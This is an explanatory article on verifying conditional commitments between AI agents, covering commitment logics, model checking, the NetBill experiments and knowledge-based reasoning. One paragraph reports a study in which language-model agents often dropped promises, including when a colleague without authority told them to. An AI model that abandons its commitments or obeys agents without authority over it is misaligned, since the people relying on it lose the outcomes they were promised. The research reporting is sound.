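# Automatically verifying conditional commitments between AI systems

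## What a conditional commitment is and what it means to verify one

A conditional commitment is one agent's promise to another to bring something about if a stated condition comes true, such as "if you pay, I will send the data". An agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation and has some freedom in how it acts. Verifying a commitment means establishing that the agents will honour it, ideally by machine and before they are deployed. The subject combines two branches of computer science. Research on multi-agent systems treats commitments as objects that programs can store, pass on and reason about. Formal verification provides methods for showing that a system meets its specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must do.

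### The four parts

Researchers write a conditional commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor is the agent that makes the commitment to another agent, the creditor. The antecedent is the condition, and the consequent is what the debtor promises if the condition holds. For example, a seller that promises to deliver data if the buyer pays has the commitment C(seller, buyer, paid, delivered).

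The antecedent was a later addition. The computer scientist Munindar Singh gave an early formal definition in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999). It also had four places, but they were the debtor, the creditor, a single condition to bring about, and a "context group", the community or marketplace whose norms apply and which settles disputes. Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems* treats the conditional form as the normal one, so an unconditional commitment is one whose antecedent is "true".

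A commitment becomes detached when its antecedent comes true and discharged when its consequent does. If it is detached and the consequent never comes true, the debtor has violated it. If neither ever comes true, it expires (Singh, *Service-Oriented Computing*, 2019). The two can happen in either order, so a seller that sends the data before getting the money has discharged its commitment early. Whether a commitment can exist when its antecedent could never come true depends on the definition. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Conditional Commitments and their Applications* (El Kholy, 2016) allows this for "weak" commitments but not for "strong" ones.

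### Promises, contracts and policies

A plain promise may carry no condition, and people usually read it as a sign of what the speaker intends. A commitment in the technical sense does not depend on intention. In Singh's example, a friend promises a lift to the airport and does not turn up. He may have been entirely sincere and then forgotten or had an emergency, but he has still violated his commitment, and an observer can tell this without knowing what he was thinking. This makes it easier for a machine to judge violations, because the verdict depends only on events.

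A legal contract typically bundles many commitments together and has a court behind it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that contracts work because a party in breach may have to pay compensation and so has a reason to comply. This breaks down with AI agents because the agent is generally not a legal person that can answer for a breach (though the people or companies behind it may be liable), a legal duty would not by itself give a program a reason to comply, and money does not undo every harm. A formal commitment has no court of its own, but its condition is precise enough for a program to check. The check only helps if the parties wrote down what they meant.

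The most important distinction for verification is between a commitment and a policy, the rule or program by which an agent chooses its actions. The two are easy to confuse, since "if the customer pays, send a cello string" could be either. In Singh's account, the commitment is public and leaves many details open, such as whether the merchant sends the oldest string in stock or the one nearest the ladder. The merchant's private policy settles those details. A policy can also fail to meet the agent's commitments. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to all 120 passengers, but its policy cannot seat them all if they all show up.

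The basic question in verifying a commitment is whether the debtor's policy brings about what the commitment requires in every situation that can arise. Singh is wary of this question because asking how to guarantee compliance assumes control over the agents, which the engineer of an open system gives up by specifying only their interaction. El Kholy also starts from this lack of control, but concludes that designers should check for bad behaviour at design time, since they cannot count on agents to behave as expected. The two positions are compatible up to a point, but Singh's leaves a practical difficulty. Nobody can tell from a commitment alone what its debtor will do, so whoever runs the check needs the debtor's policy, or a description of it that they have reason to trust, and a rival firm may not want to hand that over.

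### Why agents with different owners need commitments

Within a single firm, an engineer could program every agent to behave instead of relying on commitments, but this is not possible across firms. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe markets in which the agents of different people and organisations trade with one another. In one of their scenarios, an agent that does a physical job for another first pays a third agent for a summary of what is going on elsewhere, to find out whether the price on offer is fair. They note that there may be no single party with access to the global state of such a system. The buyer's owner cannot rewrite the seller's agent and usually cannot look inside it, but the two sides can share a statement of who owes what to whom, and on what condition.

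Agents built on language models already make promises of this kind, but they don't keep them reliably. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, placed six language models in a scripted workplace chat. Each had promised a colleague to do something once a condition held, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. When nobody cancelled the promise and the operator had set no rule about cancellations, the models still failed to carry it out in 8% to 64% of runs. Some of these failures came from one task whose instructions left out the text to post. Only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator, may release a debtor from a commitment. It is harder to excuse that two of the more capable models dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague with no such authority told them to. Adding a one-paragraph rule to the instructions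 largely fixed this in those two models, which is encouraging, but the experiment shows this only for the runs it included.

### A model of the buyer and the seller

Model checking can cover all the runs. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe it as an automatic method that searches a model exhaustively to check whether a property holds. If the property fails, the search normally returns a counterexample, which is a specific run that breaks it. The model is a simplified mathematical description of the system, made up of a finite set of states, the possible steps between them, and a list of the basic facts true in each state.

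The standard kind of model for several agents is the interpreted system. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), a paper on a model checker for multi-agent systems, defines each agent by a finite set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol and a transition rule. A local state holds the information available to the agent. The protocol, which serves as the policy, lists the actions open to the agent in each local state. The transition rule gives the agent's next local state once every agent has acted. The environment is treated as another agent. A global state consists of one local state for each agent, including the environment.

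For example, a buyer pays a seller for data, then sends a notice of payment over a channel that can lose it. The buyer resends the notice until the data arrive. The seller waits for the notice and delivers the data at the step after it arrives. Three facts describe the global state: whether the buyer has paid, whether the seller has received the notice, and whether the seller has delivered the data. The channel is the environment, and it either passes on each copy of the notice or loses it.

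| State | Paid | Notice received | Delivered | What can happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s0 | no | no | no | buyer waits (s0) or pays (s1) |
| s1 | yes | no | no | channel loses the notice (s1) or passes it on (s2) |
| s2 | yes | yes | no | seller delivers (s3) |
| s3 | yes | yes | yes | nothing further changes (s3) |

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, but only these four are reachable from the start. The other four would need a notice without a payment, or a delivery without a notice. (This relies on the channel losing messages without ever forging them. With a forged notice, a seller could deliver to a buyer who had not paid.)

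The buyer sees whether it has paid and whether the data have arrived. The seller sees whether the notice has arrived and whether it has delivered the data. In an interpreted system, an agent cannot distinguish two global states when its local state is the same in both. The buyer therefore cannot distinguish s1 from s2, which is why it keeps resending, and the seller cannot distinguish s0 from s1.

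### Stating the property and searching for a failure

Stating the property requires a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. The statement mainly uses two temporal operators. A path is an endless sequence of states, each reachable from the previous one in a single step.

- AG φ holds in a state if φ is true in every state on every path from there ("always, on every path").
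- AF φ holds in a state if every path from there reaches a state where φ is true ("eventually, on every path"). The starting state counts, so AF φ holds at once if φ is already true.

A first attempt at the seller's commitment is AG(paid → AF delivered), which means that whenever the buyer has paid, the data eventually arrive, whatever else happens. Delivery before payment also satisfies the formula, because data stay delivered once they arrive.

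A model checker can evaluate this property by first finding the states where AF delivered holds. It starts with the states where "delivered" is true, which is only s3, and then repeatedly adds any state whose next states are all already in the set. This adds s2, whose only next state is s3. The set stops growing there, since s1 can lead back to itself and s0 does not qualify either. The property requires every reachable state in which the buyer has paid to be in this set. The buyer has paid in s1, which is reachable but not in the set, so the commitment fails.

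The counterexample is the path s0, s1, s1, s1 and so on for ever, on which the buyer pays and the channel loses every copy of the notice. One natural repair is for the engineer to add a fairness condition, which excludes any path on which the buyer resends for ever and no copy gets through. The property then holds, but only under an assumption about the channel that somebody has to justify. Another is for the parties to change the antecedent from payment to receipt of the notice. The formula AG(notice received → AF delivered) is true in this model with no assumption about the channel, but it is a weaker promise, because a buyer whose notices are all lost can lose its money without the seller violating the commitment.

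Testing would probably have missed the problem. If the channel loses one copy in ten, a tester who allows for twenty copies will see all of them lost about once in 10²⁰ runs. A test also has to stop eventually, and if nothing has been delivered by then, the tester cannot tell whether the message is late or will never arrive. Model checking can detect that a message will never arrive, because an endless path through finitely many states must revisit some state, so a loop can represent an infinite failure. Testing has the large advantage of running the actual software, while model checking examines only a description of it.

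The search above was certain to end because the set could only grow and there were only four states to put in it. The same is true for any finite model and any formula built from operators of this kind, so whether the model satisfies the formula is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Clarke and colleagues report that the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Modest changes can make the problem undecidable. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues proved that verification is undecidable in general when any number of agents may join and leave while the system runs, as one would expect in an open market. An algorithm can still solve some instances of an undecidable problem easily, and they found one restricted class of such systems for which an algorithm always gives the answer.

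### What "verified" can mean

If someone reports that the seller's commitment "has been verified", they could be answering any of several questions.

- Does the model keep the commitment? For the buyer and the seller it does if the channel is fair, and otherwise it does not.
- Do the parties know when the commitment is triggered? In s1 the buyer has paid and the seller already owes the data, but the seller cannot tell s1 from s0, so it does not know that it owes anything.
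- Can the debtor keep the commitment, and will it? The model simply stipulates that the seller delivers. A real seller might not have the data, or might do better by pocketing the money. Where agents can read each other's code, their owners may be able to choose programs that neither gains by replacing, a program equilibrium.
- Can a machine compute the check? Some questions about commitments are undecidable, and others are decidable but would take far too long.
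- Does the running system match the model? Clarke and colleagues ask for a relation between the two that can itself be checked, so that whatever holds of the model also holds of the system. For hardware, engineers can often supply one. For a seller that runs on a language model it is much less clear what the relation would be, and one response is to demand a machine-checkable proof before each single action.

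## Writing commitments in temporal logic and checking them

The formula AG(paid → AF delivered) does not specify a debtor or a creditor. It is true in any model where delivery always follows payment, even if nobody promised anything. An engineer needs a formula that includes the commitment itself to check whether the seller still owes the data or whether the buyer has released the seller.

Engineers used to work around this by representing commitments as ordinary variables, data structures or processes in an existing model checker. In *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011) argued that this translation is error-prone and loses the meaning of a commitment, so they made commitment an operator of the logic instead. Their logic, CTLC, extends computation tree logic (CTL), the temporal logic that includes AG and AF. It adds a formula for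 unconditional commitments, C(i, j, φ), which means that agent i is committed to agent j to bring about φ.

### From CTLC to conditional commitments

In CTLC and its successors, C(i, j, φ) is true in a state if φ is true in every state "accessible" from it. CTLC's rule for accessibility compares the local states of both debtor and creditor, but El Menshawy and colleagues observe in one of their proofs that whether one state is accessible from a different one depends only on whether the debtor can tell the two apart. The creditor therefore has almost no effect, and a CTLC commitment is very close to a statement about what the debtor knows.

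Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues (2012) refined the logic in *Communicative Commitments* so that a commitment depends on communication between the two agents. Their version, CTLC+, still had the awkward consequence that a commitment remains active at the moment it is fulfilled. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Conditional Commitments* (El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a customer who has just transferred $500 to a merchant but, according to the logic, is still committed to sending $500.

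Antecedents arrived with El Kholy, El Menshawy and colleagues (2013), in *Representing and Reasoning about Communicative Conditional Commitments*, who also removed the $500 problem. In their logic an accessible state has to be exactly one step away, and a commitment counts as fulfilled only in a state where it is no longer true. El Kholy then added the actions by which agents cancel a commitment or pass it on, and built a model checker for the result, MCMAS+, on top of MCMAS. (In 2017 El Kholy, Bentahar and colleagues described a checker for the same kind of logic under the name SMC4AC.)

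### Weak and strong commitments

Each agent has some variables that stand for communication channels, and two agents can communicate if they share one. For a debtor i and a creditor j, state t is accessible from state s if:

- the system can move from s to t in one step;
- the debtor's local state is the same in s and t;
- i and j share at least one variable, and the creditor's copy of it in t has the value that the debtor's copy had in s;
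- the creditor's other channel variables have the same values in s and t.

The picture behind this is a message in transit. The debtor sends a value and does not change, and one step later the creditor has received it. The logic has two kinds of conditional commitment, where ψ is the antecedent and φ the consequent:

- The weak commitment WCC(i, j, ψ, φ) is true in s if φ is true in every accessible state where ψ is true.
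- The strong commitment SCC(i, j, ψ, φ) is true in s if the weak one is true there and, in addition, ψ is true in at least one accessible state.

Both conditions concern only states one step ahead, and both test the antecedent and the consequent in the same state. A promise of later delivery therefore needs a temporal operator inside the consequent, as in SCC(seller, buyer, paid, AF delivered). In their 2015 article, El Kholy and colleagues instead formalise a pharmacist's promise with the consequent EF deliverMedicine, where EF means "on at least one path, eventually". A pharmacist who takes the money and always could hand over the medicine, but never does, satisfies this consequent. El Kholy's later thesis mostly uses AF for promises of this kind.

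A weak commitment can be active even if its antecedent can never occur. Suppose a seller promises to send the data if the buyer pays in Roman coins, and no accessible state contains such a payment. The weak commitment is then true because it has no state in which to fail. The weak commitment *not* to send the data if the buyer pays in Roman coins is true for the same reason. Strong commitments cannot be true in this way, so no agent can be strongly committed to a contradiction, or to both φ and its negation on the same antecedent. El Kholy keeps weak commitments because earlier work allowed them and because they are flexible. For example, a merchant can commit to making an offer on request whether or not any customer is able to ask. A surgeon's promise to replace an organ, however, should be strong, since it means little if no organ can be found.

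An antecedent counts as "possible" here only if it is true in an accessible state, which is one step away. If a buyer must register before paying, the seller is not strongly committed until registration is complete, even though the buyer could always have registered and then paid. An engineer can avoid this by writing the antecedent as EF paid, but that changes the promise to "if you are able to pay, I will deliver".

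### Why the implication is not enough

Instead of making a weak conditional commitment, the seller can commit unconditionally to the implication "if paid, then delivered". El Kholy proves that WCC(i, j, ψ, φ) is equivalent to C(i, j, ψ → φ), provided that C uses the same accessible states.

The trouble is that an implication can be true for the wrong reason. "If paid, then delivered" is logically the same as "if not delivered, then not paid", so a seller can make it true by ensuring that the buyer never gets to pay. Nobody who accepts an offer of data for money understands it as a promise of that sort. For a strong commitment El Kholy proves a different equivalence:

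SCC(i, j, ψ, φ) ≡ C(i, j, ψ → φ) ∧ ¬C(i, j, ¬ψ)

The second half means the debtor is not committed to the antecedent being false. This excludes a seller who promises the implication but also guarantees that no payment can be made. A strong commitment therefore requires both the implication and a real possibility that the antecedent comes true.

Neither equivalence holds if C is the older operator of CTLC+, which also covers states several steps away. If one of those states contains a payment without a delivery, the implication fails there, while the conditional commitment remains true because it covers only states one step ahead.

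### Cancelling a commitment or passing it on

The logic has an operator for each of five actions. Each operator requires that the commitment was true in the previous state, that the present state is accessible from that state, and that the right agent has just taken the action. For a strong commitment from i to j, the operators also require the following.

| Action | Taken by | What must be true in the present state |
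| --- | --- | --- |
| Fulfil | debtor | The antecedent is true and the commitment is no longer active |
| Cancel | debtor | The antecedent is false and the commitment is no longer active |
| Release | creditor | The antecedent is false and the commitment is no longer active |
| Delegate | debtor | As for cancel, and a new debtor k has the same commitment to j |
| Assign | creditor | As for release, and i has the same commitment to a new creditor k |

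By the definition of a strong commitment, the consequent follows from the antecedent, so the condition for "fulfil" includes only the antecedent. Since "cancel" needs a false antecedent, a seller cannot cancel once the buyer has paid, which seems right. But a buyer who has paid also cannot release the seller, even if the two have agreed on a refund. Günay, Liu and Zhang (2016), in *PROMOCA*, use a life cycle in which the creditor can release the debtor before or after the antecedent comes true, which is closer to how people settle such cases.

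El Kholy's logic has no operator for violation. In their 2015 article, El Kholy and colleagues express violation as EF(SCC ∧ AG ¬Fulfilled), which means that on some path the commitment becomes active and it is never fulfilled on any path from that point.

### How the algorithm works

MCMAS+ evaluates a formula from the inside outwards. For each part of the formula it computes the set of states where that part is true, beginning with the basic facts. "Not" becomes the complement of a set and "or" becomes a union, while the temporal operators use the standard CTL procedures. For a weak commitment WCC(i, j, ψ, φ), the algorithm

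1. finds the set X of states where ψ is true;
2. finds the set Y of states where φ is false;
3. finds every state from which some member of both X and Y is accessible;
4. returns all the other states.

For a strong commitment it also discards any state from which no member of X is accessible. For "fulfil", it keeps the states where the antecedent is true, the commitment is false, and a "fulfil" action has just led there from a state where the commitment was active. The other four actions work in much the same way. Finally, MCMAS+ checks whether the set for the whole formula contains every initial state. If it does, the property holds.

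### The buyer and the seller, worked by hand

In the buyer-seller model, nothing has happened in s0, the buyer has paid in s1, the notice has arrived in s2 and the data have arrived in s3. The system can stay in s0 and s1 for ever, but not in s2. AF delivered is true only in s2 and s3, because the channel may lose every copy of the notice and leave the system in s1. AG(paid → AF delivered) therefore fails, since the buyer has already paid in s1.

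A fairness assumption repairs this by telling the checker to consider only paths that are outside s1 infinitely often. MCMAS supports assumptions of this kind. To see the effect, treat AF delivered as shorthand for ¬EG ¬delivered, where EG means "on at least one path, always". The calculation then goes like this:

1. "Not delivered" is true in s0, s1 and s2.
2. EG ¬delivered is true in those of the three from which some fair path avoids delivery for ever. State s0 qualifies, because the buyer may simply never pay. State s1 does not, because the only way to avoid delivery from s1 is to stay there. Nor does s2, which can only lead to s3.
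3. AF delivered is therefore true in the other states, s1, s2 and s3.
4. These are exactly the states where the buyer has paid, so the property holds.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on why notices get lost. If the channel loses each copy independently with probability 0.1, the probability that no copy ever arrives is zero. If the seller can block the buyer's messages, the losses are not independent, and the assumption excludes the failure the buyer should worry about.

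The same model can show what the commitment operator adds. Suppose that the two agents share one channel variable, the seller's standing offer, which never changes. The states accessible for the seller's commitment are then the next states in which the seller's own local state is the same: s0 and s1 from s0, s1 from s1, and s3 from s3. None is accessible from s2, because the seller changes when it delivers. The algorithm gives these sets for the antecedent "paid" and the consequent "AF delivered":

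| Set of states | All paths | Fair paths only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paid" is true (X) | s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3 |
| AF delivered is false (Y) | s0, s1 | s0 |
| A state in both X and Y is accessible | s0, s1 | none |
| Weak commitment is true | s2, s3 | s0, s1, s2, s3 |
| Strong commitment is true | s3 | s0, s1, s3 |

Without the fairness assumption, the seller is not committed in s0, because the definition makes a commitment true only if the consequent follows in the accessible states. The definition therefore excludes commitments that bad luck could prevent the seller from keeping, which is surprising. A seller who always keeps the money and never sends the data is a more troubling case. This seller can be modeled by replacing the step from s2 to s3 with a loop at s2. Neither kind of commitment is then true in any reachable state, so the formula for violation is also false and the seller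 counts as having broken no commitment.

A strong commitment to deliver can exist only if the model contains some branch on which delivery happens, so the operator can represent a seller that might cheat but not one that is certain to cheat. This fits poorly with the idea that a commitment is a public fact that holds whatever the debtor intends. To detect a seller that is certain to cheat, an engineer would do better to record the promise as an ordinary fact and check AG((promised ∧ paid) → AF delivered), the older approach that CTLC was meant to replace.

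In the four-state model, the fulfilment operator is never true, even for the honest seller, because the seller's local state changes on delivery and because the commitment is still true in s3 afterwards. The violation formula would then wrongly be true of the honest seller. (The 2013 and 2015 definitions exclude this model because they require every state to have an accessible state, and s2 has none.) El Kholy's own models avoid these problems because the debtor's local state does not change when it delivers, and an extra state ends the commitment.

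### The NetBill experiments

The standard test case is NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap information goods online, such as journal articles. A customer asks for a quote, the merchant makes an offer, and the customer accepts or rejects it. The merchant then delivers, the customer pays and the merchant sends a receipt. (In the real protocol the merchant sends the goods encrypted and withholds the key until payment, but the models leave out the encryption and the banks.) El Kholy describes this with three strong commitments:

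- the merchant will eventually deliver if the customer accepts the quote;
- the customer will eventually pay if it accepts the goods;
- the merchant will eventually send a receipt if it receives the payment.

El Kholy checked eight properties, and all eight were true in every experiment. Six require that the protocol can reach some situation, such as one in which the merchant has fulfilled a commitment to present a quote. One is a safety property, which requires that the customer never sends a payment unless the merchant is strongly committed to a receipt. The last is a liveness property, which requires that whenever the merchant has delivered, there is a path on which the customer becomes strongly committed to pay. Only the safety property comes close to testing whether anybody keeps a commitment, since being strongly committed to a receipt implies that the receipt follows. The three properties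 about fulfilment require only that it happens on some path.

The table combines El Kholy's results with a run for three agents from the 2015 article.

| Agents | Memory (MB) | Time (seconds) | Reachable states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 0.02 | 12 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.04 | 144 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.4 | 20,736 |
| 18 | 23 | 1.9 | 3.0 million |
| 24 | 46 | 6.9 | 430 million |
| 30 | 66 | 19.3 | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ |
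| 45 | 3,181 | 46,807 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The tool checked 10¹⁶ states in 13 hours on a desktop computer, which is impressive. The state counts in these experiments are exact powers of 12, because each group of three agents (a customer, a merchant and an environment agent that holds the protocol) has 12 states. The run with 45 agents has 12¹⁵ states, the same number as fifteen copies of the protocol running side by side without affecting one another. In a real market, one customer's order might use up a merchant's stock, so that the merchant fails another customer. The experiments show that the tool can handle a very large state space built from small parts, but they give much less evidence that it can handle agents whose dealings affect one another. The 2015 article also reports the same times for the runs with 6 to 30 agents but lists only two properties, so it is unclear which properties the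 times refer to.

El Kholy compares MCMAS+ with indirect methods, which translate the commitments into another logic and pass the result to an existing checker. With six agents, one indirect method took 631 seconds and used 84 MB, while MCMAS+ took 0.041 seconds and used 9 MB. Another indirect method took 5,123 seconds with eight agents. The direct checker for CTLC took 1,128 seconds with ten customers and ten merchants, reported as 20 agents. The matching MCMAS+ run is reported as 30 agents because El Kholy also counts the ten environment agents, so comparing runs by reported agent count would exaggerate the difference. That run took 19 seconds, almost 60 times as fast, though the machines and models were different.

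### What the complexity results mean

El Kholy proves two results about how hard the checking problem is. They differ in how the engineer supplies the model.

If the model is explicit, meaning a complete list of states and steps, checking commitments is P-complete, with the same time bound as for plain CTL. In practice, an engineer who can list all the states can also check the commitments, and doubling the length of the list about doubles the checking time.

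Engineers usually describe each agent separately, as a "concurrent program", rather than listing the states, and the checker combines the descriptions. The problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of these descriptions, which are much shorter than a list of states. An algorithm can solve it in memory that grows only polynomially, but every known algorithm may need exponential time in the worst case. In the run with 45 agents, a list with one byte per state would take up about 15 petabytes. MCMAS+ used 3 gigabytes because it stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compressed form that works well when the states have a regular structure.

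Model checking plain CTL is also PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs, so adding commitments does not put the problem in a harder class. The proof translates each commitment into a logic with labelled steps. An accessible state is represented by a step with a special label, and the strong commitment becomes "some step with this label leads to a state where ψ holds, and every such step leads to a state where ψ implies φ". El Kholy also takes the slow growth of memory in the NetBill runs as confirmation of the theory, but a handful of regular examples cannot confirm a worst-case result.

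### Deadlines and probabilities

A commitment to do something "eventually" sets no deadline. *Model Checking Real-Time Conditional Commitment Logic using Transformation* (El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, 2017) allows deadlines inside commitments, so that AF≤15 φ means that φ comes true within 15 steps on every path. In one example, an aircraft's landing-gear control software commits to the pilot to retract the gear and close the doors within 15 time units once the handle is up. The method translates the problem for NuSMV, an existing model checker. It was tested on an ordering protocol with 3 to 66 agents, so indirect methods can sometimes handle more than tiny systems. The problem remains PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs.

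In the buyer and seller example, the fairness assumption is no longer enough once delivery has a deadline. It ensures that some notice gets through but doesn't limit how many are lost first, so AG(paid → AF≤n delivered) fails for every n. The formula holds if the channel never loses more than k copies in a row and the deadline is at least k + 2 steps, which allows for k losses, one successful notice and one delivery.

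A probability may be more useful than either. If the channel loses one copy in ten, each independently, the data have a 99.9% chance of arriving within four steps of the payment. Günay and colleagues built a language and a checker, ProMoca, for such problems. An engineer describes one agent's commitments, goals and behaviour, and its beliefs about the other agents. ProMoca then computes how likely the agent is to keep its commitments and reach its goals. In one of their examples, a merchant delivers on time with a probability of 0.9 when the weather is bad. The results depend on the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, which Günay and colleagues accept may be wrong or incomplete.

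### Why would the debtor pay?

The main objection to all these logics is that they describe what an agent has committed to do without giving a self-interested agent any reason to do it. Günay and colleagues acknowledge that commitments do not force an agent to do anything, and that a merchant may decide to sell the goods to somebody else for a better profit. In the CTLC experiments on NetBill, El Menshawy and colleagues found that the customer can violate its commitment to pay. The checker can establish that such a path exists, but the model contains no information about whether a customer would take it.

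Defenders can fairly reply that these methods were never meant to check whether the seller gains by keeping the money, which no one can ask until someone has stated precisely what the seller owes. An engineer checking their own agent doesn't need to consider its motives, because they wrote its policy. A buyer does, because the seller's owner can switch to a more profitable policy. Even ProMoca, which represents goals, takes the agent's behaviour as given and does not look for a more profitable alternative. To find one, a checker would have to compare the policies open to the seller and know what each is worth to its owner.

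## Checking what each agent knows about the condition

A seller whose policy is to deliver to every buyer who pays will still fail those whose payments it never learns about. Similarly, a buyer can object to a broken commitment only if it can tell that the seller broke it. Epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about knowledge, lets an engineer write these knowledge requirements as formulas for a model checker.

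### Knowledge and indistinguishable states

In an interpreted system, agent i knows φ in a state, written K(i, φ), if φ is true in every reachable state where i has the same local state. The actual state is always one of these states, so an agent can only know what is true. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) used definitions of this kind to analyse networks of computers.

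Even an object without a mind can have knowledge in this sense. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a lamp switch that, when off, "knows" the lamp is unlit, because the lamp is never lit while the switch is off. By this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its information, even if it could never work it out. An agent that has seen the product of two huge primes counts as knowing the primes.

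Applied to the four-state model, the definition gives two results:

- K(seller, paid) is true in s2 and s3. In s1 the buyer has paid, but the seller cannot rule out s0, where nothing has happened.
- K(buyer, K(seller, paid)) is true only in s3, after delivery. In s2 the notice has arrived and the seller does know about the payment, but the buyer cannot rule out s1.

In s3 the payment is common knowledge, meaning that both agents know of it, both know that both know of it, and so on without end. This is because delivery in the model never fails and both agents see the delivery at the same step. On a real network, the data could get lost as easily as the notice.

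### What an acknowledgement adds

Suppose the seller acknowledges the notice over the same unreliable channel before sending any data. The buyer then confirms the acknowledgement, the seller replies to the confirmation, and so on. The table shows what each agent knows after the buyer has paid.

| Messages that have arrived | The buyer cannot rule out that | The seller cannot rule out that | Seller knows of the payment | Buyer knows that the seller knows | Seller knows that the buyer knows that the seller knows |
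| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | the notice has arrived | the buyer never paid | no | no | no |
| Notice | the notice was lost | the acknowledgement has arrived | yes | no | no |
| Notice and acknowledgement | the confirmation has arrived | the acknowledgement was lost | yes | yes | no |
| Notice, acknowledgement and confirmation | the confirmation was lost | its reply has arrived | yes | yes | yes |

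Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, but its sender cannot tell that it arrived. The payment is not common knowledge in any row. Common knowledge would require the buyer to have paid in every state that can be reached through a chain in which each state looks the same as the next to at least one agent. From the bottom row, such a chain goes up the table one row at a time and ends in a state where the buyer never paid. More messages lengthen the chain but do not break it, so they cannot make the payment common knowledge.

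### Coordinated attack

Halpern and Moses proved that this holds in general. Their main example was the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray had formulated in 1978. Two generals are camped on opposite hills and will win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack if no message gets through.

Halpern and Moses showed that the generals can attack only when the attack is common knowledge between them. They also showed that, if communication is not guaranteed, a fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been so without any messages. So generals who must never attack alone can never attack at all, even if every messenger gets through.

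A simpler proof of the same conclusion removes the messages one at a time. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The other general must therefore attack even if that message is lost, so the message was unnecessary. Repeating this argument leaves a plan that needs no messages, which contradicts the assumption that neither general attacks without a message.

Allowing the generals to attack at different times does not help. Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol in which anyone ever attacks can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. This explains why AG(paid → AF delivered) needed an assumption about the channel. If the buyer is free not to pay and the seller delivers only to buyers who have paid, no exchange of messages can make the formula true without such an assumption.

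Common knowledge can be impossible to reach even if every message is certain to arrive. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second, and the sender cannot tell which. Each round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" then takes another second, so the two sides never reach common knowledge. A shared clock would solve this, because the sender could timestamp the message and both sides would know when the second had passed. But Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems never keep time precisely enough for this. For most purposes a weaker state is enough, such as one in which everyone learns a fact within a second of each other.

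These results rule out guarantees, but not high probabilities. If messages are lost independently, resending them is enough. An adversary that chooses which messages to block is harder to beat. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study an algorithm in which one agent secretly rolls a die with R sides and sends the result along with its messages. Over R rounds, each agent tracks how many levels of knowledge it has reached. The agents disagree only if the adversary stops the messages at the level shown on the die, which has a probability of at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no algorithm can do better. The agents therefore need 100 rounds to reduce the risk to 1%, which is a lot for a small purchase.

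### Which commitments need common knowledge

Most commitments do not need common knowledge. Moses proved three theorems about how much knowledge different kinds of action require when an agent's local state determines whether it acts.

**One agent acts on a condition.** An agent that may act only when a condition is true must know that the condition is true when it acts. Otherwise, it would also act in some other state that looks the same to it but in which the condition is false. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away Alice, even though she has plenty of money in her account. "If you pay, I will deliver" is usually a commitment of this kind, because the seller also wants to refuse buyers who haven't paid. Without that restriction, the seller could keep the commitment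 by sending the data to everyone, without knowing who had paid.

**Ordered actions by several agents require nested knowledge.** Suppose a buyer may pay only once a bank has approved its loan, and a seller delivers only after the buyer has paid. When the seller delivers, it must know that the buyer knows that the bank has approved the loan. Ordinary messages can provide this knowledge if enough of them arrive.

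Agents that must act at the same time need common knowledge that the condition holds. For example, if two owners want to swap digital assets and neither is willing to go first, they cannot guarantee the swap over a channel that may lose messages, because they cannot gain common knowledge through it.

Traders can avoid the last problem by using an escrow, so that they don't have to act simultaneously. *On the specification and verification of atomic swap smart contracts* (van der Meyden, 2018) describes a short blockchain program that collects both assets and then swaps them. Either owner can withdraw their asset before the swap. If Alice tries to withdraw just as Bob completes the swap, she is sure to get either her own asset or Bob's, but can't be sure which. Both owners also have to trust the program and the platform it runs on.

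### How checkers evaluate knowledge

MCMAS and another model checker, MCK, can both evaluate formulas about knowledge. If an agent's local state is all it has to go on, evaluating K(i, φ) takes three steps:

1. Find the reachable states where φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state that looks the same to agent i as one of these.
3. Return all the other reachable states.

To find the states where φ is common knowledge, a checker starts with all the reachable states. It removes any state in which some agent does not know both that φ is true and that the actual state is still in the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. When φ is "paid" in the four-state model, the first pass leaves s2 and s3, and the second leaves only s3.

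In MCK, the engineer declares which variables each agent observes and how much it remembers. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) distinguishes three levels of memory: the current observation alone, the current observation and the time, and perfect recall, in which an agent remembers everything it has observed. The choice can change the result. If the payment notice stays in the seller's inbox for only one step, a seller without memory knows about the payment only during that step, while a seller with perfect recall knows about it from then on.

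Perfect recall is the right assumption for showing that something is impossible. As Halpern and Moses point out, if agents cannot perform an action using their complete histories, they cannot perform it at all. Showing that agents with perfect recall can perform an action is less useful, since the real seller may not keep a complete log.

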